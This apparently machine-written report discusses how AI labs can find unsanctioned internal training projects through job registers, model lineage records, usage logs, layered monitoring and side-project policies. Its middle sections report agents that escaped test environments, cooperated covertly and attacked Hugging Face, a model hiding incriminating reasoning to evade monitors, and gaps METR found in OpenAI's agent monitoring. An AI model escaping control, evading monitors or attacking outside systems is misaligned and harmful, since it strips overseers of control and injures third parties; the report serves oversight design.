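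A public challenge based on data from the MIT Supercloud, a research cluster, is closer to what an AI lab needs. Participants get about a minute of CPU and GPU measurements from a job and have to identify which type of neural network it was training. This is harder than telling training from other work, since the jobs all do roughly the same thing.

Neither project was designed to find unapproved work, and the results would not carry over directly. Cryptocurrency mining looks odd on a science cluster, but Project B probably uses the lab's own training code and looks like hundreds of approved runs. The classifier is useful only together with the register, because it can detect that a job is training a model, but only the register shows that the project was supposed to be testing one.

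That combination would catch Project B but might miss Project C. Project C's agents test changes to a training method, and their owner's team may well have a registered project for that. The kind of work would match the registered project, and the budget might too. To catch Project C, the register would have to include whether a project's agents are allowed to start jobs by themselves.

### Tracking derived models

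Job records show that someone trained a model. A lab also needs to know which model the job produced, because that model can outlast the job by years. A useful record of the new model would include the model it was derived from, the job that trained it, its training data, its owner, the tests it has passed and the location of every copy.

The easiest time to create the entry is during training, when the lab's training code can write it automatically whenever it saves a checkpoint. The lab can then search its storage for model files that have no entry. Large models are hard to overlook because, at two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes.

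Identifying an unlabelled file is harder. A hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, will match exact copies of a model wherever they are stored. But even one step of training changes the weights and so the hash, which means hashes cannot link Project B's model to the original. Comparing the two models' weights usually reveals the link, because light retraining changes them only slightly. A model trained on another model's answers may share no weights with it, so the entry should include the source of the training data.

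Encrypting checkpoints could also help a lab track who uses its models. Anyone who wants to use an encrypted checkpoint needs a key, so a lab that recorded each key request would have a list of who had opened which model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists checkpoint encryption among the measures that protect GPT-6 Astra and similar models inside the company, and presents it as a security measure.

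This is the most valuable step for Project B. The search would find a large model with no entry, and comparing weights would show where it came from. If the lab later withdrew the original because of a fault, it would know to withdraw this version too. The model's new entry would not show that it refuses less often, since only a test can show that, but the space for test results would be empty.

Project A makes no model. Project C leaves behind many small test models, which matter less than the training method its agents recommend. If a colleague adopts the method, it enters the lab's shared code as an ordinary edit. To trace Project C's influence, a lab would have to record which experiments led to important changes in the training code, as well as which models were derived from which others.

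### Logging the use of internal models

A usage log records who sent requests to which model, from what program, when, and how much they used. It is the only record likely to show Project A, which would appear as three engineers' accounts sending the same type of request in the same format, often within seconds of each other. The log would also show Project C's agents working through the night, and Project B's model if colleagues used it through the lab's normal service.

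Heavy use alone is weak evidence of an unapproved project at a company where everyone uses AI. Stix and colleagues recommend tiers of access to advanced internal models, based on what each person needs for their work, together with technical monitoring and human review. The lab could then compare its logs with each person's tier. If an engineer was given access to a helpful-only model for a security study and was still using it six months after the study ended, someone could ask the engineer why.

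Logs can also fail without anyone noticing. The faulty setting at Anthropic that switched off the biological weapons filters also switched off logging for almost a year. To catch this, a lab could compare the number of tokens its servers processed with the number in its logs. A large difference would mean that some model use was going unrecorded, whether by accident or on purpose.

OpenAI monitors what its agents do, not just the volume of requests, to detect misaligned models and unauthorised behaviour in time for people to intervene. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a report published by the evaluation group METR, found gaps in this monitoring as it stood on 21 July 2026. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), OpenAI has since said that it has patched all the flaws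 affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim.

OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The first layer of the system is a set of activation probes, which check a model's internal activity for warning signs. The next layers are an AI reviewer, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. Layered systems usually pass only suspicious cases to the next layer, because each layer takes more resources than the one before. OpenAI also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits samples of current traffic.

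Even full coverage of this kind might not reveal the invented projects. The researcher in Project B trained the model on examples of good answers, not with reinforcement learning, and the model did nothing that a monitor would flag as misaligned. Project C's agents do what their owner asked. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, when the company keeps models in isolated environments, from internal deployment, when it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. Project B's model could move from research to internal deployment as soon as a colleague borrowed it, without anyone deciding to deploy it.

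Where a lab uses its monitors can matter more than how good they are. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concludes that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. But the attack happened during tests in which the company had disabled certain safeguards to measure what the models could do. A lab will have similarly sensible reasons to exempt many other activities from its safeguards, so it needs a list of those exemptions.

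Monitors that rely on an agent's written reasoning may also become less useful. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning and could sometimes escape detection when testers told it to try. A record of the jobs an agent started or the files it changed does not depend on what the agent writes about itself.

### When an agent submits the job

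Because agents work under their owner's account, the scheduler's records no longer show who decided to run a job.

Unapproved projects become harder to find as the number of agents grows. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and run more experiments as a result. The company also says it has met its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. A researcher who gives such a system a task in the morning may not know by evening how many jobs it has submitted.

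Suppose the owner of Project C tells an agent to try ten changes to a training method. The agent submits ten jobs, reads the results and submits thirty more. An ordinary job record would show forty jobs from one employee, so an investigator could not tell whether the employee chose to run the last thirty or even knew about them.

A lab can fix much of this by giving each agent session its own identity, tied to the employee who opened it. The scheduler would then record both identities, along with the instruction or earlier result that led to each job. The investigator could trace all forty jobs to one request. If something went wrong, the lab could shut down that session without locking the employee out of everything else.

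The employee should remain the owner of all forty jobs, since somebody has to answer for them. The lab can use the trail to check whether the employee's instructions covered the thirty extra jobs. If they did, the lab needs to find out whether the employee had permission to give those instructions. If they didn't, the agent misbehaved, and the lab should check what else it did.

The Hugging Face attack showed how long it can take to identify who is responsible for an attack without a clear trail. According to the law firm Lowenstein, the agents escaped their test environment about ten days before the weekend of 18 July 2026, when OpenAI's staff found evidence in system logs that their own tests were responsible. They told Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already gone to the police by then, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026).

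Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, report that around 1,200 agents in separate test environments had been cooperating and around 700 of them took part in the attack, so there was no single responsible agent to find.

Lowenstein advises companies to check whether their logs distinguish human actions from those of agents, and whether they could reconstruct everything an agent did, from its instructions to the outcome. The firm also suggests rehearsing an incident in which the company does not yet know that its own system is responsible. Lowenstein sells legal advice on this subject, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but the rehearsal requires few resources and its scenario closely resembles what happened in July.

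### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a lab runs 20,000 jobs a week and 100 of them are unsanctioned. It builds a detector that flags 90% of the unsanctioned jobs and wrongly flags 5% of the others. This sounds like a good detector, but most of its flags would be false alarms:

- Right flags: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- Wrong flags: 0.05 × 19,900 = 995
- Share of flags that are right: 90 / (90 + 995) ≈ 8%

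Unsanctioned jobs are so rare, at one for every 199 approved jobs, that even a small error rate among the approved jobs produces far more false flags than correct ones.

Registration helps because many wrong flags come from jobs that are unusual but approved. A very large weekend run looks suspicious until the register shows a team planned it. If registration cuts the share of approved jobs that are wrongly flagged from 5% to 0.5%, about 47% of flags would be right.

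| Situation | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 90 | 995 | 8% |
| Detector that catches 99% instead of 90% | 99 | 995 | 9% |
| Original detector with registration | 90 | 99.5 | 47% |
| With registration, but only 20 unsanctioned jobs | 18 | 99.9 | 15% |

Making the detector sensitive enough to catch nearly every unsanctioned job barely changes the share of its flags that are correct. A lab with limited time should therefore work on its register first. If each flag takes 15 minutes to check, the original detector creates 271 hours of work a week, enough for almost seven full-time reviewers. With registration, the work falls to about 47 hours, enough for slightly more than one reviewer.

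The last row is less encouraging. If most people register their projects, few unsanctioned jobs will remain, so a larger share of the detector's flags will be wrong. Reviewers may conclude that the detector has got worse when it hasn't changed.

These numbers are invented, and two of the assumptions are optimistic. Registration might make some unsanctioned jobs harder to detect, as it does with Project B, which has a valid project number. If the detector caught only 60% of unsanctioned jobs after registration, about 38% of the jobs it flagged would actually be unsanctioned.

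The calculation also assumes that the detector monitors every job. According to Claims Journal, METR's researchers estimated that OpenAI's system could monitor only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. If a detector monitored only 75% of jobs and caught 90% of the unsanctioned ones among them, it would find about 68 of the 100 unsanctioned jobs.

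Jobs also come in groups. Project C might produce forty flags in one night, all with the same explanation. Grouping flags by owner and project would reduce reviewers' work considerably, because they would not have to ask about each one. It would also help with missed jobs, because a project that runs for months gives the detector many chances to flag it, though a detector that misses one of the project's jobs will probably miss similar ones.

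With 92% of flags wrong, a lab that treated each one as evidence of misconduct would accuse about eleven innocent people for every real case, assuming one flag per person. Even with registration, slightly more than half of flags would be wrong. A flag is reason enough to ask what a job was for, but a poor reason to suspend someone's access or mention the matter in their performance review. Staff may also respond badly to being watched, which is another reason to keep the first contact mild.

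### Asking the owner

Last, the reviewer sends the job's owner a short message asking what the job is for and which project it belongs to. Most answers should settle the matter in a minute or two by explaining that the owner chose the wrong project number, or that the project changed and nobody updated the register. In either case, the reviewer corrects the entry and closes the flag.

The lab should follow up a flag about a new model with no entry before one about a job that ran slightly over budget, because colleagues may already be using the model. The lab could ask them to stop until the owner replies, without suggesting that anyone has done anything wrong. If someone appears to have damaged other people's work or copied files out of the company, the security team should investigate before anyone contacts the owner, because a message could give a saboteur time to remove evidence.

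Busy people can easily leave unexplained activity alone. Jackson and Ford report that a team at OpenAI noticed agents posting on an improvised message board in late May 2026, and they count this among several chances the company missed. In early July, agents compromised the internal server they had been using for messages and caused an outage. The attack on Hugging Face began a few days later. OpenAI now plans to centralise its incident response.

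Such a warning is easier to recognise afterwards. Agents often do odd things, and most odd behaviour turns out to be insignificant, so the base rate applies here too. The false-alarm calculation is a reason not to punish people because of a flag alone, but the flag should still be followed up. Someone needs to be responsible for asking about it and keeping the question open until there is an answer.

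The review would treat the three projects differently. Project A's engineer would explain the script, and the reviewer could add one line to the register. Project C's owner would have to admit that nobody had agreed to let agents start jobs. The owner might also be unable to say what the agents had done the previous night, so the reviewer would need the session records.

Project B is the hardest case because its researcher could answer every question truthfully and still leave out the problem. The researcher knows that the model is for debugging and works well, but not that it refuses less often than the original. The reviewer would learn more by asking which safety tests the new model has had since it was trained.

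## Does tighter control push projects further underground?

Tighter control can push some projects further underground, but research does not show that it usually does. In some experiments, people cheated more when they knew they were being watched, but in restaurants, theft-detection software reduced theft. Nobody seems to have tested either effect at an AI lab. Strict rules there could also catch safety researchers whose jobs involve talking to outsiders.

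### Experiments in which monitoring backfired

*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) summarises the best-known evidence, published in full in the Journal of Management as "Stripped of Agency". The researchers first surveyed more than 100 American employees, some of whom were monitored at work. The monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, disregard instructions, steal office equipment, damage property and work slowly on purpose.

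A survey can't separate cause from effect here, since an employer with a theft problem has good reason to install cameras. The researchers therefore gave another 200 employees a series of tasks and told half of them they would be under electronic surveillance. Everyone then had a chance to cheat, and the people who thought they were being watched were more likely to do so.

The proposed explanation is that monitoring weakens people's sense of responsibility. People behave well partly because of rewards and punishments and partly because they hold themselves to a standard. Monitored participants were more likely to say that responsibility for their behaviour lay with whoever oversaw the surveillance, which made it easier for them to act against their own standards.

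Monitored people cheated less when they felt fairly treated. The researchers varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether participants received the promised cash reward. Thiel and colleagues still expect monitoring to weaken people's sense of responsibility somewhat, however well an employer behaves.

Their summary does not include how much more the monitored group cheated, but the size of the experiment indicates roughly how large a difference it could detect. If 30 of the 100 unmonitored people had cheated, about 44 of the 100 monitored people would have had to cheat for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level in a simple comparison. Experiments of this size can reliably detect only large effects, and their estimates of the effects they find tend to be too large.

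In a broader review, *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined results from 70 independent samples. They found only a weak link between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour, meaning anything an employee does that harms the employer. The link was in the same direction as in the results from Thiel and colleagues.

Monitoring can also weaken other measures that reduce misconduct. Burbano and Chiles (2021), in *Mitigating gig and remote worker misconduct*, hired gig workers for a task in which the researchers could observe misconduct. Telling the workers about the employer's social and environmental commitments reduced misconduct, as did giving them an ethics code. Most of the improvement disappeared when the workers also learned that the employer was monitoring them, possibly because they felt less trusted. AI labs often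 appeal to their mission, so they may have more goodwill to lose than a gig employer.

### Why monitoring reduced theft in restaurants

The clearest evidence for monitoring comes from *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015), which studied 392 restaurants whose owners installed software to detect theft by staff. The owners installed it at different times, so the study could compare restaurants that had the software with those that did not yet have it. Theft fell and productivity rose, mainly because existing staff changed their behaviour rather than because dishonest staff left.

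Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can deter theft of this kind, but point out that the studies supporting this generally involve a specific form of misconduct and an immediate response. A shop worker, for example, knows that stealing on camera means dismissal. Under general surveillance, people are less sure what would get them into trouble, so their own sense of right and wrong matters more.

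The studies also measured different things. The restaurant study measured theft, which the software was monitoring, while Thiel and colleagues asked about many kinds of rule-breaking, some of which an employer's monitoring might never detect. Monitoring could therefore reduce the misconduct it covers while increasing other kinds. *Does Monitoring Reduce the Agent's Preference for Honesty?* (2016) hypothesises that monitored people become more dishonest when they can cheat in ways that aren't monitored, because monitoring damages trust and makes cheating easier to justify.

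At a lab, a project outside the scope of the controls might run on a personal cloud account or a research cluster exempt from logging. If the researcher in Project B copied the model to a personal account to avoid questions, a well-meant project would become a serious security breach.

A lab could not tell from the number of projects it detects whether new controls were deterring employees from starting projects or leading them to hide their projects better. Suppose employees start 100 unsanctioned projects a year and the lab finds 30. The figures below show two hypothetical outcomes of tighter control.

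| | Projects started | Share the lab finds | Found | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new controls | 100 | 30% | 30 | 70 |
| Controls mostly deter people | 70 | 20% | 14 | 56 |
| Controls mostly make people hide | 90 | 10% | 9 | 81 |

In the last row, more projects run undetected than before. A manager could still easily take the change for success, because the number of projects found falls by more than half in both cases. If the share the lab finds drops to 10%, the controls have to deter at least 23 of the 100 projects to keep the undetected number from rising.

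Neptune's staff reported less bootlegging after the company tightened its selection of early ideas. The tighter selection seems to have deterred them, although they may also have become less willing to admit to bootlegging.

### What carries over to AI researchers?

The weaker sense of responsibility probably carries over, but it might show up as carelessness instead of theft. The researcher in Project B might wrongly assume that the lab's monitoring would have flagged the retrained model if it were unsafe. A lab should therefore tell staff what its monitoring does not cover.

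Fair treatment should matter here too, because its importance doesn't depend on the kind of work. Thiel and colleagues recommend giving employees a say in when surveillance is appropriate, access to their own data and an explanation of what the employer collects. They cite a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised acceptance by about 70%. But researchers who are happy to have their job records monitored might still break the rules by running projects that the records don't reveal.

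The amount of cheating in the experiments is a poor guide to how much rule-breaking to expect in an AI lab. The participants did short tasks for an employer they hardly knew and stood to gain from cheating. Bootleggers usually mean to help their company, and an AI researcher caught breaking a serious rule could lose an unusually well-paid job.

The restaurant result applies only to rules that people know they are breaking. A waiter who pockets a customer's payment knows it is theft, but the engineer in Project A may not know that a small script needs approval. Monitoring could deter someone from mining cryptocurrency on company chips without preventing that script or Project C, whose owner could reasonably think the team lead had agreed.

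Labs also can't avoid monitoring altogether, because they need records of jobs and model use to investigate accidents and manage their chips. They can realistically decide only how much more data to collect and how to use it. Comparing existing records with a project register adds little surveillance, whereas reading employees' messages to find out why they ran a job is far more intrusive and would probably damage trust more.

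### What managers do when they find a project

How leaders respond to a project once it is discovered may matter as much as the monitoring. Lin, Mainemelis and Kark (2016) distinguish five leader responses to creative deviance: forgiving, rewarding, punishing, ignoring and manipulating. They treat later disobedience and later creative performance as separate outcomes, because a response that makes someone more obedient could also make them less inventive.

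A lab must also consider whether anyone reviews what the employee made. The effects in this table are inferences about a lab, not measured results.

| Response | What the employee may learn | Likely effect on an unreviewed model |
|---|---|---|
| Forgiving | Admitting to a project is fairly safe | The employee helps with a review, if the manager asks for one |
| Rewarding | Permission matters less than a good result | Colleagues adopt the model, perhaps before anyone tests it |
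| Punishing | The project was a mistake, or getting caught was | The lab reviews this model, but people hide the next one better |
| Ignoring | Silence means consent | The model stays in use without a review |
| Manipulating | The manager will use the violation as leverage | The manager now has a reason to hide the model too |

David Packard ordered a Hewlett-Packard engineer to abandon a display, and the engineer ignored him. Packard later gave the engineer a medal for defiance, but only after the displays had sold. An engineer who hears this story learns that disobedience is acceptable when it works, though nobody knows beforehand whether it will. A lab that wants to praise the researcher in Project B for a good debugging model could at least wait for the safety tests.

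Punishment, by contrast, discourages disclosure. Fear of it made Neptune's specialists reluctant to discuss bootlegging even with outside researchers, so they were presumably no keener to tell their managers. But a lab can't forgive everything. Most colleagues would think it unfair to treat someone who restarts Project C's agents after a clear order to stop the same as someone who never knew that the agents needed approval.

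Research managers may be most tempted to ignore a project, since they often see underground work as harmless. A drug company that does this mostly loses some working hours, but at an AI lab the manager may be the only person who can send a new model for testing, so ignoring the project amounts to letting people use the model untested.

### When the rules catch safety work

Insider-risk rules, which companies use to prevent leaks and misuse by their own staff, can also catch safety researchers, who read sensitive records, run models that behave badly and discuss their findings with outside experts. Some of this looks to a security team much like preparation for a leak.

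On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three employees. The company said its investigation had confirmed violations of its policies and found a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026).

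A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They say they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation and that he made every effort to follow them. Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to make sure AI models can still be monitored. He says he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

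Jasmine Wang, by contrast, had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. Messages from both accounts appeared in one inbox, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes. If she is right, part of the fault lay with a permission that should have been removed, much like the setting at Anthropic that gave contractors access to unfiltered models.

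The three also say that the reasons they heard were brief. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says the company thought he spoke too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies doing.

OpenAI denies that it was punishing criticism, saying in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also says it agrees with their recommendations, which include keeping outside safety auditors inside the company. But Forlini notes in *Controversy swirls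 at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) that the company has not disclosed specific reasons.

The company may well have evidence that it can't publish for legal or privacy reasons, and a lab can't let each employee decide which secrets to share. The former employees' account is more detailed, but they are describing their own conduct and may not know everything the investigation found. Both sides could also be partly right, since someone can act in good faith under changing rules and still break one.

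Whoever is right, the lack of detail can affect remaining staff. According to the letter, former colleagues are now afraid to speak. This is plausible, though the claim comes from people with a grievance and there is no survey to test it. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong will probably avoid more than the rules forbid, including useful conversations with evaluators. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. This would also help OpenAI, which could then cite a written rule when someone broke it.

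A similar dispute earlier involved Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* names as one of the two. By his account, which the blogger thezvi summarises in *OpenAI #8*, he wrote a memo criticising OpenAI's security, shared it with the board after a major security incident, and received a reprimand. He says OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking a document that contained nothing confidential. Both disputes involved disagreement about what staff could share, but they don't prove that OpenAI uses its rules against critics.

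None of these five people is known to have run an unsanctioned project, so their cases provide little direct evidence about hidden training runs, but they matter here because of what other researchers might infer from them. Suppose a researcher tests an internal model without approval and finds that it sabotages code. Reporting the result would reveal the unapproved test, so the researcher might keep quiet even where whistleblower law protects the report. The lab could avoid this by acting on the finding first and dealing with the missing approval separately.

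## How can a lab bring side projects into the open?

A lab can bring many side projects into the open by letting staff start small ones without approval, as long as they put each one on a list. Companies have tried at least five similar arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who decides that a project may start | When anyone else learns of it | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted free time (3M, Google) | The employee | When the employee wants helpers or more time | A share of working hours |
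| Open access to compute (DeepSeek) | The employee | When the idea needs a team | Half of working hours, and whatever chips are free |
| Seed fund (the company Imperial College researchers advised) | Whoever awards the money | At the application | The size of the grant |
| Separate exploratory unit (Google, LinkedIn, Anthropic) | The unit's leaders or top executives | Before or soon after the start | The unit's staff and budget, sometimes with milestones |
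| Suggestion system (HCL; proposed at Ford) | The employee submits, and reviewers choose | When the employee writes the idea down | Depends on the reviewers |

Nobody designed these arrangements to catch unreviewed AI models. The strongest evidence concerns suggestion systems, because one company tested its own in a randomised experiment.

### Free time at 3M and Google

3M has let staff spend 15% of their paid time on side projects since 1948, and MIT ILP's *If You Cut Employees Some Slack, Will They Innovate?* notes that few companies, if any, have kept such a policy for as long. 3M credits the policy with the Post-it Note, but Criscuolo and ter Wal (2017), in *Don't cramp my style!*, use the same product as an example of bootlegging. They write that the company abandoned a glue that didn't stick properly, and its inventor worked on it in secret for six years until a colleague helped find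 a use for it. Both accounts could be true, since free time lets people continue work that the company has dropped, so the Post-it Note is weak evidence for either official free time or bootlegging.

In their 2004 *Founders' IPO Letter*, Google's founders encouraged staff to spend 20% of their time on "what they think will most benefit Google." They named Google News and an advertising product as prototypes that came out of it. But Business Insider's *The truth about Google's famous '20% time' policy* quotes a book by Laszlo Bock, then Google's head of human resources, who wrote that only about 10% of staff were using the time when the company last checked. Google had no written guidelines for it. Someone with an idea typically spent 5 or 10% of their week on it until it showed results, and then volunteers joined and it took up more time.

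If a tenth of Google's staff spent a tenth of their time on side projects, those projects used about 1% of the company's working hours. That is also Augsdörfer's upper estimate for secret work at European companies, though the match may be a coincidence. Permission alone doesn't seem to free up many hours. Marissa Mayer, a former Google executive, called the company's 20% time "120% time" because people did it on top of their normal jobs. Built In's *'20 Percent Time' Is Just One Way to Make Room* reports that employees at Atlassian, a software company with a similar policy, also found it hard to make time for side projects.

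Google's permission for side projects may also have weakened. In 2013, PhoneArena's *Google's famous "20% time" which created Gmail, GTalk, and Google Sky* reported that Google had started to require approval for 20% projects and had then told managers not to give it. PhoneArena's *Google says 20% time is going strong, and Google Now is proof* reports Google's reply that 20% time was "alive and well" and had produced its assistant Google Now. *Google's 20% 'project' has become AI's 120% 'attention'* (2026), an essay by an engineer who joined Google some twenty years earlier, describes 20% time as a policy that Google and almost all other companies no longer run.

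Free time that needs a manager's approval works like any other approval process, so an employee who expects a refusal still has the same reason to hide the work. Even in its best years, Google's 20% time protected an idea only until its owner pitched it. Eric Schmidt, the company's former chief executive, called the review of new product ideas "brutal", according to Search Engine Journal's *Former Google CEO Describes ‘Brutal’ Review Process For New Projects*.

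### DeepSeek's open cluster

The Chinese company DeepSeek gives its researchers chips as well as time, according to its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that anyone with an idea could use the training cluster's chips at any time without approval. Researchers could also recruit one another, since the company had no separate departments. When an idea looked promising, management allocated resources to it.

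The interview gives the example of multi-head latent attention, a method that cuts the memory a language model needs while it runs. It compresses the data a model stores about every earlier word in a text. The interviewers put its memory use at 5–13% of the usual method's, and they had heard that it began with a young researcher's personal interest. Liang replied that the researcher had summarised how attention methods were evolving and then thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek formed a team to develop the idea, and the team took months to make it work.

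An AI researcher told the interviewers that most companies would have rejected such an idea at the decision stage for lack of confidence, which supports letting people start without approval. But Liang doesn't say how many chips the researcher behind the idea used before the team existed, or whether anyone kept the idea quiet. The story shows that one person had an idea and a company paid to develop it, which also happens under stricter rules.

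Liang described a similar arrangement in May 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he said that management tries to limit assigned tasks to half of working time, and that staff spend the rest on research they choose, as long as compute is available. *Despite China's 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't* (Royle, 2026) quotes him as saying that "no one manages them."

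Royle describes the audience as staff, but Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) identifies the event as an investor meeting whose transcript leaked in July. A founder raising money has good reason to make the company sound attractive to researchers. Liang has also not confirmed the recording, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026).

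The 2024 account doesn't mention the condition about available compute. That condition may reflect a tighter supply of chips, which Liang told the investors was the main constraint on Chinese labs. He also said that free exploratory research needs very few chips because it depends on ideas. This is plausible for a researcher trying a new attention method on a small model, but much less so for Project C, whose agents can generate experiments as fast as the cluster can run them.

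DeepSeek's rules ration chips and hours, but Liang mentions no list of self-directed projects or check on the models they produce. ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of very advanced AI never came up in the four-hour meeting. Colleagues in a company without departments may well hear about most projects anyway, but a lab with thousands of staff couldn't rely on that.

### Seed funds and separate units

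A seed fund pays for early work on ideas that employees propose. Imperial College Business School's *Multinationals are rich in R&D talent* describes one at a multinational that spends around $2 billion a year on research and development. The company learned from Imperial's researchers that its technologists were spending 14% of their time on hidden projects. This is presumably the same company as in the Neptune study, since the researchers and the figure match.

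The company then introduced seed funding for early, bottom-up ideas to give researchers some freedom and managers some control. Business units later identified several funded projects that had led to new products. That is encouraging, but Imperial is describing the benefits of its own research, and it gives no figures for applications, refusals or failures. It also doesn't report whether hidden work declined, which would be the most useful result for a lab that wants to know what is running on its chips.

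Fourteen per cent of the time of Neptune's 600 senior specialists equals the work of 84 full-time employees. Small grants would probably replace only part of that. Grant applicants must also persuade somebody before doing the experiment, which many bootleggers are trying to avoid. Criscuolo and ter Wal make this objection themselves, noting that with a seed fund people develop ideas in the open, where early criticism can end them before they have matured.

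Separate units avoid some of this by giving a few people official time and a team. Google's Area 120 gave employees longer stretches to work on one idea, according to MIT Sloan. At LinkedIn's incubator, top executives screened projects before admitting them and then checked their progress against milestones. Units of this kind also produced Claude Code at Anthropic and NotebookLM, a research assistant, at Google. *The inside story of building NotebookLM* (Gartenberg, 2025) traces NotebookLM to a small Google Labs team that built the first prototype in six weeks in 2022. Four years later, more than 30 million people were using it, according to *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* (Woodward, 2026).

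These are successes that companies chose to publicise, so they don't show how often such units produce anything. A unit also does nothing for the engineers outside it. The makers of Projects A, B and C all have other jobs, and none would join a new team just to write a script or try a training method.

### Evidence from Kickstarter and HCL

Companies rarely give free time to a random half of their staff, so its effects are hard to measure. *Slack Time and Innovation* (Agrawal, Catalini and colleagues, 2018) used university breaks to estimate them. It covered 165,410 projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter from 2009 to 2015, and compared the same American cities in weeks when their top universities were on break and weeks when they weren't. People launched up to 45% more projects during breaks. When engineering schools were on break, technology projects increased and art projects did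 not, and the reverse was true of art schools. People also launched more projects on days when universities closed because of snow. These checks make a good case that free time caused the increase.

The additional projects were a mixed lot. Breaks brought more projects of very low value and more of high value, but fewer in the middle. The researchers explain this with a simple model in which a project's value is the quality of the idea, q, times the effort put into it, e. Effort has a cost that depends on c, which is lower when people have little else to do:

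payoff = q × e − c × e² / 2

The payoff is highest when effort e = q / c. If c halves, a person puts twice as much effort into an idea and gets twice the value from it, and weaker ideas become worth trying. AI agents similarly lower the cost of a researcher's time, so a lab that gives its staff agents should probably expect more side projects, both good and bad.

Kickstarter also tightened its rules in two categories during the period. Afterwards, the share of top-value projects and team projects in those categories rose more during breaks, which suggests that free time works better with some screening. But students posting on a public website differ a lot from employees with a boss, and Kickstarter screened for quality rather than safety.

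The evidence on suggestion systems comes from *A Field Experiment in Motivating Employee Ideas*, in which Gibbs, Neckermann and Siemroth analysed an experiment at HCL Technologies, an Indian outsourcing and software company. HCL already had an online portal for ideas. It wanted employees to submit improvements there instead of quietly making them on their own, partly so that management could see them.

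HCL randomly assigned 19 client teams, with more than 11,000 employees, to a rewarded group or a control group. For 13 months, people on the rewarded teams earned points for ideas that clients accepted. An accepted idea was worth about 2.2% of a junior employee's monthly take-home pay, and a top rating from the client after implementation added roughly 40%.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the reward |
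|---|---|
| Share of employees willing and able to take part | Up almost 18 percentage points |
| Ideas per participating employee | Down 0.26 over 13 months |
| Total number of ideas | No change |
| Chance that a reviewed idea went to the client | Up 19–21 percentage points |
| Chance that HCL accepted a reviewed idea for implementation | Up 15–18 percentage points |

The rise in participation is less certain than it looks. It is a statistical estimate that includes people who were willing to submit ideas but had none. The share of employees who submitted ideas fell in both groups, but further in the control group. HCL's comparison of averages had suggested that the reward didn't work. Gibbs and colleagues reached a different conclusion after they adjusted for earlier differences between the teams and left out ideas still under review, and HCL then adopted a similar reward for the whole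 company. With only 19 teams, such adjustments can greatly affect the result. Even so, random assignment makes the study far better evidence than a list of famous products.

After the reward ended, participation stayed wider for at least another 13 months, but the quality of ideas fell back to its earlier level. That result could be acceptable to a lab compiling a project register, which needs nearly everyone to take part but doesn't need every project to be brilliant. However, the reward did not increase the number of ideas, so a bonus for successful side projects might not lead people to disclose many more of them. HCL's later scheme also gave points for submitting an idea. In a lab, giving points for every entry would probably lead people to invent a few projects just to earn them.

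An employee who has already built something has less reason to use a suggestion system than one who needs help. *New MIT SMR Research Details How Managers Can and Must Mine Underground* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2023) reports that the Ford researchers worked on this problem in three workshops with managers, support staff and underground innovators. Workshops can produce a sensible design, but they don't test whether people will use it. According to Utrecht University, missionary projects often come to light eventually, but companies easily overlook projects that solve a personal problem or satisfy someone's curiosity. A suggestion system is likely to miss the script in Project A because its maker has nothing to gain by submitting it.

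### An intake process for three projects

A lab could combine parts of these arrangements in one intake process. The numbers in the proposal below are invented, and most of the evidence for its parts comes from other industries.

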